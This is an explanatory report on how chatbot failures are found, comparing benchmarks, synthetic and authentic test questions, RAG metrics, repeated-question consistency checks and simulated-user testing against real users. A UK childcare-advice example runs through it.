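# Chatbot failures: what automated evaluation detects and what only testing with real users reveals

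## What counts as a chatbot failure and how each method looks for one

A chatbot is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks for a person through conversation. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue the text it is given. Companies, hospitals and local councils now offer chatbots to the public and want to know how they will fail, preferably before releasing them.

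There are two broad ways to look for chatbot failures. One is automated evaluation, in which software asks the questions and grades the replies, and no person uses the chatbot. The other is to watch people try to get something done with it. Automated tests can run thousands of times overnight, while tests with people are slow and require recruiting and paying participants. It therefore matters which failures automated evaluation can detect and which appear only when real people use the chatbot.

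A chatbot conversation can fail in any or all of four ways. A component can fail, as when the software fetches the wrong document. An answer can be false, incomplete or against policy. The conversation as a whole can go wrong because nobody repairs a misunderstanding. The result for the person can also be bad, such as a wrong decision or an abandoned task.

### A parent asks about childcare

This invented example uses real childcare rules. A mother in England works twenty hours a week and claims Universal Credit (the main British benefit for people on low incomes). Her son turned nine months old in June 2026, and she wants him in nursery from September. In mid-August, she asks her council's chatbot, "can i get free nursery hours from sept, im on UC".

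She can. Working parents of children this age get up to 30 hours of free childcare a week for 38 weeks of the year. According to the government guide *Get free childcare if you're working*, she has to apply online, get an 11-digit code and give it to her nursery. Solihull Council's *Funded childcare for under fives* gives 31 August as the deadline for the September term. She should not apply for Tax-Free Childcare, a separate scheme in which the government tops up money that parents pay into an online account. Under the rules in *If you get Universal Credit or childcare vouchers*, nobody can get it while claiming Universal Credit.

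The council's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it first finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. Suppose the search step returns an old copy of the government guide. Children under three got only 15 hours until September 2025, so a copy from that summer gives 15 as the current figure. Retrieving it is a component failure, whether or not it makes the answer wrong. The mother gets the wrong number if she asks how many hours she can have, but she gets the right answer if she asks only about the deadline, because both versions of the guide give 31 August.

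Now suppose the search works but the writing goes wrong. The chatbot has retrieved the current pages and still tells her that she can have Tax-Free Childcare on top of Universal Credit. This is false, and she could easily act on it, because a single online form covers both the free hours and Tax-Free Childcare. LITRG's guide *Tax-free childcare* warns about claiming Tax-Free Childcare by accident, after which the account stays active for about three months.

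False answers are the failures that make the news. *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (Associated Press, 2024) describes a city chatbot that gave small businesses illegal advice. *Council refuses to answer questions about AI carer tool failures* (2025) reports that when Putney.news asked two London councils' chatbot for unpaid carers about preventing falls at home, the reply was incoherent and inaccurate. A chatbot can also get the facts right but break policy by skipping or reordering steps. *PRISM* (2026), a study of 35 business chatbots, gives examples such as asking customers why they want to cancel before checking that they are eligible to.

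For the conversation-level failure, suppose the mother asks about "the tax free hours", an easy muddle between the two schemes. The chatbot takes her to mean Tax-Free Childcare and replies, correctly, that she can't have it alongside Universal Credit. She writes that she means the hours at nursery. The chatbot replies, again correctly, that parents can spend Tax-Free Childcare at a registered nursery. She gives up. Each reply is accurate about the scheme it describes, so someone marking the replies one at a time could pass them all, while someone reading the whole transcript would see that the chatbot had misunderstood her question.

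This kind of failure is common. For *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), college students reported on their own ChatGPT conversations for two weeks. The students reported that 45 of 194 conversations failed, and that in 15 of those the model answered a different question from the one they meant. Many people also don't push back as the mother did. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes a user behaviour in which the person lets the chatbot's wrong inference stand.

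In the last variant, everything the chatbot says is true. It tells her that working parents can get 30 hours, that the deadline for applying is 31 August, and that once approved she will get an 11-digit code for her nursery. She thanks it and gives it five stars. But she filled in the nursery's own application form in July, so she thinks she has already applied and waits for the code. On 1 September the nursery asks for it. She finds the government form and gets a code that evening, but her free hours won't start until January. Codes issued from 1 September onwards don't count for the autumn, according to Devon County Council's *HMRC Working Entitlement deadline 31st August 2026*.

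A chatbot's answer can fail even when nothing in it is false. *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Langevin, Lordon and colleagues, 2021) sets out usability rules for chatbots and voice assistants, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative talk. Grice asked speakers to be truthful, to give the right amount of information, to be relevant and to be clear. The council's chatbot was truthful, but the word "applying" was unclear to this reader because she remembered the July form.

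One could fairly call the reply incomplete, since it should have told her that the application goes to the government, not the nursery. But somebody has to think of that requirement before a test can include it, and the most likely way to think of it is to watch a parent make the mistake. The fault then becomes an ordinary answer-level one that software can check for every night. An Oxford study of people asking chatbots for medical advice found that the gap is real.

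### The methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, scored the same way for every system. The council might write 200 childcare questions with approved answers and test every new version of the chatbot on them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every objective.

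Writing 200 questions is tedious, so teams often use synthetic questions, which a language model writes, usually from the documents that the chatbot draws on. Authentic questions are ones that real or intended users wrote for their own purposes. Given the funded-hours page, a model might generate "What is the application deadline for the autumn term?" The mother wrote "sept" and "UC", left out an apostrophe, and did not ask about a deadline.

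A simulated user is a language model told to play the customer or patient and converse with the chatbot. Because the simulated user writes its replies during the conversation, a tool such as *ChatChecker* (2025) can test a chatbot without sample dialogues to compare against. The team still needs a way to grade the transcripts.

Automated evaluation often uses a language-model judge, a model that scores an answer or a whole conversation against written criteria. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) gave a judge model the same instructions as their human raters, with criteria including relevance, correctness and clarity. Long transcripts are harder to score. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models struggled to tell whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake, though those transcripts were debates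 between models, not customer chats.

An outcome check applies a fixed rule to test whether the task was completed, whatever was said in the conversation. For example, it may compare the final database with the correct one. This suits a chatbot that books appointments or issues refunds. The council's chatbot only gives advice, and the tax authority holds the mother's application, so the council has no database to compare.

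In a usability test, people attempt set tasks with the system while observers record what happens. The council could ask ten parents to find out what they need to do about nursery and by when, then ask each one what they will do next. Their answers would reveal the misreading of "applying" if any of the ten shared it.

Live monitoring is the continuing review of real conversations after release. LGSCO, the ombudsman for complaints about English councils, says its own chatbot handles between one and two thousand interactions a month. Staff monitor it daily and each week review the questions it could not answer. That routine would miss the mother's case, because her question did get an answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gathered views from experts in government, industry and universities, including the complaint that "It's often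 unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

| Method | Record it leaves | Who or what decides that something went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A reply and a mark for each question | The answer key, and so whoever wrote it |
| Synthetic questions | The same, plus the passage behind each question | The model that wrote the expected answer, unless a person checks it |
| Simulated user | Full transcripts of artificial conversations | A judge model, a rule or an outcome check |
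| Language-model judge | A score, often with a written reason | The judge model, using criteria that people wrote |
| Outcome check | The final state of the database | A rule |
| Usability test | Recordings, notes and each participant's result | Observers, who can also ask the participant |
| Live monitoring | Logs, ratings and complaints | Reviewing staff, and the users who bother to complain |

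Only the usability test routinely records task success, meaning whether the person ended with the right result. An outcome check can also measure it when the result is stored in a database. Star ratings record satisfaction, which is how good the person says the conversation was, and they can be high even when the task fails. The students in the study by Ojewale and colleagues gave an average of 4.19 out of 5 while failing at almost a quarter of what they set out to do. They chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rate is weak evidence about student use in general, but that selection doesn't easily explain the gap between rating and result. In one conversation whose transcript looked productive, the student needed 16 follow-up messages and noted that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time, but still gave a 4.

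### Missed failures and false alarms

Any method for detecting failures can make two kinds of mistakes. It can miss a conversation that failed, or raise a false alarm by flagging one that was fine. The miss rate is the share of failed conversations that the method passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good conversations that it flags.

Since good conversations usually far outnumber bad ones, even a modest false-alarm rate can leave a team reviewing mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 conversations failed, and a judge model misses one failure in five and flags one good conversation in ten. It catches 40 failures and misses 10, but it also flags 95 good conversations. Staff who read the 135 flagged transcripts find a real failure in fewer than a third of them.

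Hand-written tests can easily produce both mistakes. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) describes Botium, a tool for testing chatbots that follow scripted flows. When a Botium test compares replies with a list of acceptable ones, a correct reply that is worded differently fails, which is a false alarm. When a test doesn't specify an expected reply, any reply passes, even a wrong one. Simulated users can also cause false alarms. One of the ten failure categories in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) is for conversations in which the simulated customer fell out of character, which is a fault in the tester rather than the chatbot.

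Calculating either rate requires knowing which conversations really failed. Clerissi and Micucci plan to find out by planting single defects in copies of 45 chatbots and counting how many each testing tool detects. This is a sound way to measure how often a tool misses software faults, but it can't cover the mother's misreading of "applying," because a user's misunderstanding can't be planted in the code.

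Asking users also misses some errors, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. For that reason, Ojewale and colleagues treat their count of seven conversations with factual errors as a lower bound.

Different methods can disagree about the same system, in either direction. A pilot by NIST (2025) tested applications with both scripted prompts and people using them in realistic settings, and gave risk scores out of 10, with higher meaning worse. A meal planner scored 6.30 on the script and 2.80 with people. An application that was supposed to avoid television spoilers scored 2.29 on the script and 4.29 with people. Users and expert annotators also differed over that application's sessions with people: the users' answers gave a score of 5.00 and the annotators' gave 3.58. The meal planner's higher score on the script is not necessarily a false alarm, because the script and the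 people may have tested different things. The script had only eight prompts, and one of them asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which ordinary users may never type.

### Validity

That is a problem of validity, which is whether a score measures what people use it to claim. Suppose the council's chatbot gets 96 of 100 benchmark questions right. This is decent evidence that it answers similar questions correctly. For the chatbot to "work for parents", parents would also have to ask similar questions, understand the replies and act on them in time. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) sensibly calls for stronger evidence when the gap between the measurement and the claim is wider.

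There is often a wide gap between what published benchmarks test and what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 benchmarks by 29 experts. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. One of the review's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles large ones.

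Sometimes the score depends on something nobody meant to measure. Abeysinghe and Circi used software to rate how closely their chatbot's answers resembled answers written by people. On questions that required applying information, the same chatbot answers scored 0.44 against an expert's answers and 0.24 against a novice's.

Tests with people have to meet the same standard. A parent doing a set task in a quiet room with an observer beside her may well read more carefully than one using her phone while holding a baby.

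*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) quotes an older survey by Ivory and Hearst, which says that users' preferences and misconceptions "can only be unveiled via usability testing" and other standard inquiry. This quotation is weaker than the popular claim that some failures show up only with real users, because the survey's list of such inquiry includes heuristic evaluation, in which experts inspect a system against a set of rules and no user takes part. The quotation also describes tools from before language models could simulate a user, such as a confused parent.

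The claim that only users reveal a failure therefore needs testing. This requires a chatbot that has been through both kinds of evaluation, a failure that users encountered but the automated tests missed, and a serious attempt to build an automated test that would have caught it beforehand. A simulated mother who had already completed a nursery form might also have waited for the code, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought to include the form in the simulation.

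## Testing answers with benchmarks and generated questions

### Building a question set and scoring the answers

A council that wants 200 childcare questions for its benchmark can start from the pages its chatbot searches. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes how employees of the telecoms company Orange did this for a chatbot that answers questions about the company's business. Orange had 479 documents, the longest with 14,025 words. The team split them at their headings into pages of at most 1,000 words and assigned the pages to employees at random. For each page, an employee wrote up to five questions with answers and marked the words that supported each answer. Of the 96 questions in the final set, 15 had no answer in the documents, and the right reply to those was something like "I don't know".

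A language model can write test questions in minutes. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, typically gave GPT-4o 20 documents from a collection and had it write five questions about each, all answerable from that document. A set made this way contains no unanswerable questions unless someone adds them.

The team then asks the chatbot each question and saves the passages the search returned and the answer the model wrote from them. It scores the two separately, because the team can't tell from a wrong answer alone what to fix. If the council's chatbot says 15 hours and the search returned last summer's guide, the fault is in the search, and rewriting the model's instructions won't help. A right answer is also worth checking if the search didn't return the right page. The model may have learned the rule in training, so it could keep giving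 the same answer after the rule changes.

A common score for the search step is Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the first five results. If the council asks 200 questions and the right page is in the top five for 170 of them, Hit@5 is 0.85. A page in fifth place counts as much as one in first, but a page in sixth doesn't count. This cutoff can reflect how a chatbot works, since Orange's passes only its five best passages to the language model.

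In a document of 14,025 words, a chatbot can easily retrieve the wrong passage, so finding the right document doesn't guarantee a good answer. When Brabant counted any passage from the right document as a success, the results had almost no correlation with how good two human evaluators thought the answers were (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Counting how many of the marked words were retrieved did better, with a correlation of 0.35.

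Groundedness is the share of statements in the written answer that the retrieved passages support. Suppose the chatbot tells the mother that she can have 30 hours, that they cover 38 weeks of the year, that she must apply by 31 August and that she can have Tax-Free Childcare as well. The retrieved passages support the first three statements but not the last, so groundedness is 0.75. Groundedness doesn't measure whether the passages are true, so an answer of 15 hours copied accurately from last summer's outdated guide would score 1.

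Completeness is the share of the required information that the answer contains. Suppose the approved answer has four points: apply to the government, do it online, do it by 31 August, and give the code to the nursery. A chatbot answer that leaves out any one of them has a completeness of 0.75, even if the missing point is that the application goes to the government, the omission that caused the mother to lose her autumn hours.

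Brabant's results suggest that it's worth writing approved answers rather than scoring groundedness alone, even though writing them takes the most work. Scores that compared Orange's answers only with the retrieved passages matched the human evaluators' marks weakly. The best match came from a set of measures called RAGChecker, particularly its measure of completeness, which needs a reference answer. The study covered one system and 96 questions, so the exact ranking of the measures means little, but it makes sense that using a reference answer would help. When there are hundreds of answers to mark, a judge model usually marks them, and it has its own reliability problems.

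### Faults that a question set finds

A missing document is the easiest fault to find. If nobody loaded the page on application deadlines, every question about deadlines fails, and the pattern is obvious from a list of failures. A current guide that ranks below five old copies of itself shows up in the same way. A marker can also catch unsupported statements, like the one about Tax-Free Childcare, by checking them against the passages.

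Software can also ask about every topic a chatbot covers. Ten parents in a usability test might ask thirty questions, nearly all about hours and deadlines, and the page on childcare for foster parents would go untested. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built a benchmark called CitizenQuery-UK to test how well language models answer questions about public services. Answer quality varied widely within every model it tested, with a long tail of bad answers that an average score or a small sample would hide.

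Running the same set again after every change catches regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. For example, giving a model a few sample answers to imitate is a common way to improve its replies, but in the institute's tests, models given examples wrote less, became less accurate and relied on information that the government's website didn't support. A team that made this change and read only a handful of the shorter replies might well have liked them and missed the drop in accuracy.

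A list of the questions that changed from right to wrong is useful alongside the total score. On 200 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so a two-point drop could be luck. If the chatbot answered six questions about deadlines correctly last week and gets all six wrong today, the change is probably not due to luck.

### Synthetic and authentic questions compared

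These tests depend on the questions resembling the ones people will ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, checked this for MiNIonek, a chatbot for students at one faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. They also surveyed students about questions they had recently needed answered, and had 322 questions from 89 people after removing duplicates.

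The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' real questions averaged 6.8. A typical synthetic question would be "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote questions like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?"

The authentic and synthetic questions also covered different topics. Class schedules made up 27% of the authentic questions and 8% of the synthetic ones, while internships made up 2% and 10%. The generator produced no questions in the academic-calendar category. Its questions drew on 165 pages and documents, while the authentic questions that had a source in the collection needed only 53. A quarter of those authentic questions needed the university's academic calendar.

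Nearly half of the authentic questions, 157 of the 322, had no such source, and Kucia and Gawlik class them as "not directly evaluable". They depended on the student's own circumstances or on live data, or were too vague to match to one document. They were common even among questions about class schedules, the topic in highest demand, where only 47% had a page that answered them. A good chatbot would respond to such questions by asking for clarification, admitting that it doesn't know or sending the student to a person. Questions generated from the documents never test whether it does. Orange's employees deliberately wrote some unanswerable questions, but these made up only 15 of 96.

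Kucia and Gawlik ran the other 165 authentic questions and all the synthetic ones through three versions of the search step. Two used dense retrieval, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. One of these used the ChromaDB database and the other used Qdrant. The third, a hybrid version also in Qdrant, added BM25, an older technique that looks for the exact words of the question.

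| Search step | Hit@5, synthetic | Hit@5, authentic | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, hybrid | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

The hybrid leads by a clear margin on the synthetic questions, so a team with only those would pick it. On the authentic questions, it found the right page for 87 of 165, while the same database without BM25 found it for 90. The hybrid also took 1.7 times as long as that database without BM25 and eight times as long as ChromaDB. It probably lost its lead because BM25 matches exact words, and a question like "Timetable?" has far fewer words to match than a sixteen-word question.

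A difference of three questions out of 165 amounts to a tie, so Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that the ranking inverts is too strong. Even a tie, though, shows that the extra seconds brought no improvement. On the authentic questions, the hybrid's scores match ChromaDB's to three decimals on all five retrieval measures. That is a surprising coincidence for two different search methods, and the paper doesn't explain it. If one row is a copying error, the comparison between the two Qdrant versions could change.

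The drop from synthetic to authentic questions looks solid either way, because all three versions lost 29 to 37 percentage points. Set size doesn't explain it, since Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions and the hybrid never scored below 0.824. Topics don't fully explain it either, since the drop remained after they adjusted statistically for category. Class schedules were the only large category where scores were higher on authentic questions. A student's single broad keyword easily found the main schedule page, while the generator's elaborate questions made the search less accurate.

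The best real search's Hit@5 of 0.545 on the authentic questions is less impressive than it looks, because a search step that ignored the question and always returned the five pages students need most would score the same. The academic calendar alone is the right source for 25.3% of the authentic questions that have one, the top three pages cover 44.4%, and the top five cover 54.5%. The synthetic questions are spread over many more pages, so a fixed list of five scores only 0.233 on them.

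This comparison slightly favors the fixed list, because somebody has to see the questions before choosing the five pages. The real search presumably also finds some rarely needed pages that aren't on the list, and the list doesn't help a student who needs one of them. But a team should calculate this baseline for its own questions before deciding that a score is good.

The study covers one faculty and one generator on its default settings. Instructing the generator to write short, careless questions about timetables would probably close some of the gap. Survey respondents may also write less than they would type to a chatbot, which would exaggerate the difference in length. The 322 questions came from only 89 students, so they aren't independent of one another, and the results of the statistical tests are less certain than they look.

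The students also never saw a reply, since they only supplied questions and software ran the rest of the test. Someone who types "Timetable?" and gets the wrong page may lose a few seconds trying again with more words, or may believe what the page says, but the Hit@5 score is the same either way.

Collecting authentic questions takes less effort than running a usability test. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 from intended users before release. Developers can compare the length and topics of these questions with those of the synthetic set without running the chatbot.

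### When synthetic questions still pick the right system

Teams often only want to know which of two versions is better. For that, the scores don't have to be realistic as long as the order is right. To test whether synthetic questions give the right order, Van Elburg and colleagues ranked several versions of a RAG system twice, once on about 100 human questions and once on 100 synthetic ones. They did this for four collections, two based on Wikipedia and two from the software company Pega. The human questions for the Pega collections came from people using the company's own chatbots.

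They compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It goes through every pair of systems and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

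In one experiment, the versions differed only in their search settings, which passed the model one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum standard of relevance. The rankings from synthetic and human questions mostly agreed. Average tau was 0.84 when answers were scored by word overlap (BLEU) and 0.67 when they were scored by similarity of meaning. It was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come near the top. The top passage was usually enough to answer the synthetic questions, but for most sets of human questions it often wasn't.

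The other experiment kept the search the same and compared five language models. The two rankings were often only weakly related, and tau was sometimes negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The synthetic questions were simpler and more specific, which makes differences between models harder to detect. GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and reference answers, was also one of the five models tested, so the test may have favoured its style.

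With four or five systems per ranking, a single swapped pair changes tau a lot, and the study didn't test for statistical significance. The models are also old. But choosing a language model using synthetic questions generated by one of the candidates is still risky, and a team can easily do this by accident when it uses the same provider for everything.

The result for search settings seems to conflict with the one from Warsaw, where a search step improved results on the synthetic questions but didn't help students. This may be because the studies varied different things. Giving the model more passages tends to help however a question is worded, so the benefit shows up with both kinds of question set. Exact-word matching helps with long questions, and the synthetic questions were longer. Rankings based on synthetic questions probably hold for real users when the change being tested works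 about equally well on long, precise questions and on short, vague ones. An expert had also filtered one of Pega's sets to keep only "relevant and sensible questions", which might have excluded a question like "Timetable?".

### Asking more than once

In the tests described so far, the chatbot gets each question only once. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a chatbot can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, and a single try records only one of those answers.

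In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the names or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

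The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

If the council asks its chatbot one question six times and gets five right answers, the single-try score is 5/6, or 83%. The consistency score estimates how often four tries would all succeed. Six answers can form 15 different sets of four, and 5 of those sets exclude the wrong answer, so the consistency score is 5/15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of the consistency scores of its four questions. If the other three wordings never fail, the family also scores 33%.

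Some drop from the single-try figure is therefore expected. A model that failed a random 3% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The best models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question exposes only the intermittent failures. To find the consistent ones, a team needs different wordings, and one extra wording may not be enough. Among the top 12 models, most of the question families with any failure had exactly one question that the model ever got wrong, while it answered the other three correctly every time.

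These numbers don't carry over directly to a council chatbot. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so models should fail less often on ordinary questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a chatbot that reads only text avoids those errors. On the families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency. The models also had no documents to search, so the test leaves out one source of error that a RAG chatbot has.

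The results for cheaper set-ups are more worrying for public services on a budget. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, was right 84% of the time on a single try but got whole families right only 42% of the time. Having a model reason less before it answers also saves money, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 68% at the highest reasoning setting and 35% at a low one. At both settings, it nearly always got at least one answer in each family right, so a developer who tries a few questions, sees good answers and switches to the cheap setting could easily miss the drop in consistency.

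Answers can also change over weeks. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and however the question is phrased, so the wording of the answer can vary.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks. Staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, but there were a handful of clear consistency failures, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The mother's 31 August deadline, for example, belongs to the scheme in England and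 would mislead a parent in Scotland.

When a chatbot's answer changes between Sunday and Monday, the cause may be chance or a change such as a moved web page or a replaced model. While Kelly and colleagues were working on their benchmark, Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. A team can check whether chance is the cause by asking the question twenty times on the same day. If the answers vary within the day, the chatbot is unreliable on that question. If Sunday's answers are all the same and Monday's all differ from them, the team should look for what changed overnight.

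A usability test can't do any of this, because each parent asks once and sees one answer. Suppose the chatbot gets the question about Universal Credit wrong one time in twenty. If ten parents each ask it once, there is a 60% chance that all ten get the right answer and the observers see no error. Software that asks 100 times has a better than 99% chance of getting the wrong answer at least once. But the software uses the wording it was given, and if the reply is about the wrong scheme, it doesn't explain that the question was about nursery hours, as a parent might.

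## Testing whole conversations with simulated users

A parent who gets an answer about the wrong scheme can write back and say so. A simulated user can do the same, so a team can test a whole conversation instead of a single reply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind that several later studies build on.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench contains 115 tasks for an online shop's chatbot and 50 for an airline's. In one of the shop tasks, a language model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instructions tell her to raise both requests together. If the shop will only do one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The instructions add that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

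The chatbot isn't given these instructions. It gets the shop's policy and 15 tools, which are functions for looking up orders, issuing returns and so on. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both.

The simulated Mei opens with her request, and the conversation continues until she writes an agreed stop marker or the chatbot has taken 30 actions. Software then compares the shop's database with the correct one, in which the only change is that the water bottle is returned and refunded to her credit card. It also searches the chatbot's messages for the two amounts she asked about, $54.04 and $41.64. The chatbot passes this outcome check if both the database and the amounts are right, regardless of how the conversation went.

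A check like this needs tasks with exactly one correct ending. If a task doesn't specify the payment method, for example, the model playing the customer might choose a card in one run and something else in the next, so a chatbot could fail even though it did what the customer asked. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that rarely or never succeeded.

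A check of the final database can also pass a bad run. The shop's policy requires the chatbot to get the customer's confirmation before issuing a return, but a chatbot that skips this step leaves the same database as one that asks. A team that cares about the step also has to look for it in the transcript.

The council's childcare chatbot has no database to compare, so its team could ask the simulated mother at the end of the conversation what she will do next and by when, then check her reply against an approved answer. But the training data of the language model playing her may include the fact that parents apply to the government, so the model could answer correctly even if the chatbot never told her.

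### Faults that appear over several turns

In one round of the 115 shop tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the chatbot, 40 conversations failed. Four failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. Yao and colleagues read the other 36 and sorted them by cause.

In 55% of them, the chatbot gave a tool the wrong details or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp and preferred an AC adapter to a battery or USB power. Only one lamp in stock matched this request, and the chatbot picked another. The simulated customer approved it without checking, as a person in a hurry might.

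Another 25% were wrong decisions, usually because the chatbot misunderstood or ignored a rule. The shop's exchange tool works only once per order, so the policy tells the chatbot to collect every item before using it. When a customer asked to exchange "a couple of items", the chatbot exchanged the first one straight away and then could not exchange the second. A benchmark question about this rule might well have missed the fault, because a chatbot can state a rule correctly when asked and still break it later in a conversation.

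In the remaining 19%, the chatbot did only part of the job. Sometimes it lost track of a request from the start of the conversation. In one case, a customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all her orders, and the chatbot stopped after checking one.

When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the chatbot's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on the airline tasks but by only 4.4 on the shop tasks. Any team can easily repeat this experiment. If a chatbot scores nearly as well without its policy, either the tests hardly depend on the policy or the chatbot isn't using it. In both cases, a good score is weak evidence that the chatbot follows the rules.

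GPT-4o is an old model, so the kinds of fault it showed matter more now than its scores. It was inconsistent even on tasks it could do. It completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its chance of completing the same task eight times out of eight was below 25%. Kelly and colleagues later used the same calculation for repeated questions, but here the simulated customer also words things differently each time, so the score reflects some variation in the user as well as in the chatbot.

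A chatbot can also pass a test only because the simulated customer made a mistake. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately from the chatbot on τ-bench-style tasks, including some in which the customer, as well as the chatbot, can change things. In nearly a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its instructions. Teams therefore need to read some transcripts of successful conversations as well as those of failed ones.

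### Difficult customers

A language model told to act as a user with a task usually cooperates with the chatbot, which may leave the chatbot's weaknesses hidden. *ChatChecker* therefore simulates users with both standard personas, which cover typical use, and challenging ones, which push the chatbot's limits while still behaving like people. A language model writes each persona from a description of the chatbot, giving it a personality, a way of talking and a task.

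The tool's developers tried both standard and challenging personas on an assistant that guides people through setting a goal. Ten conversations with standard personas produced an average of 4.2 breakdowns, meaning replies after which the conversation was hard to continue. Ten with challenging personas produced 30.8. The conversations with challenging personas were also longer, but the breakdown rate still rose from about one in 38 replies to one in 7. On a second chatbot, which helps tourists in Cambridge, breakdowns rose only slightly, from 22.6 to 25.2, perhaps because most conversations with standard personas already broke down.

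These counts are rough because they come from a language model detector, which misclassified about a third of the replies in English test conversations labeled by humans. Crashes are easier to count. The tourist chatbot crashed more often with challenging users, but the size of the increase is unclear because the results table shows four crashes in ten conversations, while the text gives a rate of more than two-thirds.

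Telling a model to play a difficult user doesn't always work. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a model prompted to be an impatient customer wrote to a car dealership, "I expect your email today with clear numbers, no surprises." The message is brusque, but it's also a clear and complete request, which makes the chatbot's job easier. Models also tend to drift out of such a role in a long conversation.

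He and colleagues changed the model's internal state instead. They took four pairs of replies that differed only in how impatient they were, recorded the model's internal activity for each reply, and averaged the differences within the pairs. Adding this average to the model's activity while it writes makes its replies more impatient, and adding more strengthens the effect. A customer simulated this way told the dealership, "You're the one who's supposed to be helping me." The same method produced confused, sceptical and incoherent customers.

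With these customers, leading models' success rates on τ-bench tasks fell by 4% to 20% on average. The largest drop was 46%, for Kimi K2. Only the customers' manner had changed, so a team that tested with polite customers alone would have missed the weakness.

But some of these failures may not be the chatbot's fault. An incoherent customer might never make clear which item she wants, so no chatbot or human clerk could leave the database in the one correct state. Reading a sample of the failed transcripts would show how often this happens. Neither study measured how often real customers behave like this, so a team can use the results to find weak points but not to predict a failure rate.

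### The same tasks with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary simulated customers behave like real people. In the study, 451 people played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and then 31 language models played the same customers. The tasks, the outcome check and the chatbot, which was built on GPT-5.2, stayed the same, so differences in the success rate came from the customers.

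The chatbot succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. A company that relied on that model to simulate customers would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would get about 36 with people.

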